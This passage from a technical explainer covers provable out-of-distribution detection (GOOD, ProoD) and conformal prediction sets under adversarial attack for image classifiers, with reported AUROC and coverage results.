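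They also compute a guaranteed AUROC, which compares the confidence on clean in-distribution images with the proved upper bounds on confidence for OOD images. On SVHN, it was at least 0.97 for all four OOD datasets with perturbations of up to 0.03, and the classifier's accuracy was 96.3%. The guarantee was much weaker on CIFAR-10. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data and perturbations of up to 0.01, the AUROC was 0.86 without an attack, but the guaranteed AUROC was only 0.42. A guarantee below 0.5 does not rule out an attack that gives OOD images higher confidence than in-distribution images more often than not.

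GOOD also has to use a fairly shallow network for the whole classifier, which held its CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 90%. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, remove this restriction by splitting the work. In their method, ProoD, a small network with interval bounds estimates the probability d(x) that an input is familiar. An ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities, and ProoD combines the two:

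p(class | x) = d(x) · p(class | x, familiar) + (1 − d(x)) / K

Even if an attacker drives the ordinary classifier to 100% confidence, the combined confidence is at most 1/K + d(x) · (K − 1)/K. With ten classes and a proved upper bound of 0.2 on d(x), that is 28%. The ordinary classifier can therefore be any network. The small network that computes d takes up 11 megabytes, compared with 135 for the network in GOOD, and computing its bounds takes about as much computation as a couple of ordinary passes through it.

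The table shows some of the results for perturbations up to 0.01. Accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of that of outlier exposure on all three datasets.

| Familiar data | Accuracy | OOD images | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | SVHN | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.2% | SVHN | 0.915 | 0.198 | 0.197 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 97.3% | Flowers | 0.969 | 0.580 | 0.575 |

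The guarantees are almost exact, since no attack could lower any of ProoD's AUROCs by more than another 1.4 points. By contrast, when Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET on CIFAR-10 and ran their own attacks on it, its AUROC on SVHN images fell from 0.99 to 0.05.

The guaranteed values are low partly because Meinke and colleagues chose to add a constant to the small network's logit. Without it, the network tends to underestimate how familiar an input is, which hurts detection when there is no attack. If the proved upper limit on the logit is −2, confidence on a ten-class task can't exceed 21%. Adding 3, the constant they chose for CIFAR-10, raises the maximum to 76%. A developer who expects many attacks could choose a smaller constant, which would strengthen the guarantees but worsen detection of unattacked OOD images.

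An AUROC guarantee is also not enough for a user with a fixed threshold. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, no method in the comparison, including ProoD, gave a useful provable limit on the share of attacked OOD images that are accepted.

ProoD also guarantees that confidence falls towards 1/K as an input grows without limit in any direction, whereas ordinary ReLU networks become more and more confident very far from the training data. The last layer of ProoD's small network has only negative weights, so d(x) falls towards zero as the input grows. The proof requires a mild condition on the network, which held in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked.

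These guarantees don't cover familiar images, so an attacker can still change the predicted class of such an image or lower the classifier's confidence until the system rejects it. Developers can use an adversarially trained network as the ordinary classifier in ProoD, and Meinke and colleagues report that adding ProoD to such a network improved its OOD detection both with and without an attack.

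### Prediction sets instead of a confidence

Conformal prediction returns a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the correct one, rather than attaching a trustworthy confidence to a single answer. In the common "split" version, the developer runs a trained classifier on labelled images held back from training and gives each image a score, which is 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the correct class. With 1,000 such images and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 901st smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set for a new image contains every class with a probability of at least 30%. An image with 45% for cat, 35% for dog and 20% for frog gets the set {cat, dog}.

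Over many images, the set contains the correct class at least 90% of the time, however badly calibrated the classifier is, though a poor classifier produces larger sets. The proof assumes that the new images are exchangeable with the held-back ones, which in practice means that both come from the same source, and an attack breaks this assumption.

Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, propose attacking the held-back images as well. If the developer and the attacker use the same attack at the same strength, the images are exchangeable again and the guarantee holds. A stronger attack on the held-back images lowers the probability threshold, so the prediction sets grow and contain the correct class more often.

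The attacker's strength is normally unknown. Qian and Xing therefore ask for which strengths the coverage stays within a tolerance β of the target, for example between 87% and 93%. They find a range whose length is

β / (gradient norm × density of the scores at the threshold)

A stronger attack on the held-back images shifts this range towards stronger test attacks without making it longer. Smoother networks, which have smaller gradients, have a longer range. However, the theorems ignore terms that vanish only for very small perturbations, and they cover only the attack that the developer simulated. The experiments use the single-step fast gradient sign method. An attacker with a better method could push coverage below the range, so the theorems do not certify coverage under the whole threat model.

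Randomized smoothing can guarantee the coverage of prediction sets under attack. Qian and Xing describe an earlier method, Randomized Smoothed Conformal Prediction, that combines smoothing with a modified threshold. This works because an attack within R can change Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed class probability by at most R/σ, so the developer can calibrate on clean images and then lower Φ⁻¹ of the threshold by that amount. For R = 0.5σ, a threshold of 30% (Φ⁻¹ = −0.52) drops to about 15% (Φ⁻¹ = −1.02). If the correct class was in the clean image's set at the original threshold, it is also in the attacked image's set at the lowered one. Apart from sampling error, 90% coverage therefore holds for every attack within R, but the sets are larger and the method needs many noisy copies of each image.

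Adversarial training can reduce the size of the prediction sets. Qian and Xing support this with a theoretical result and experiments in which adversarially trained networks produced smaller sets under attack than normally trained ones. The coverage guarantee holds without adversarial training, but a set that contains most of the classes is of little use.
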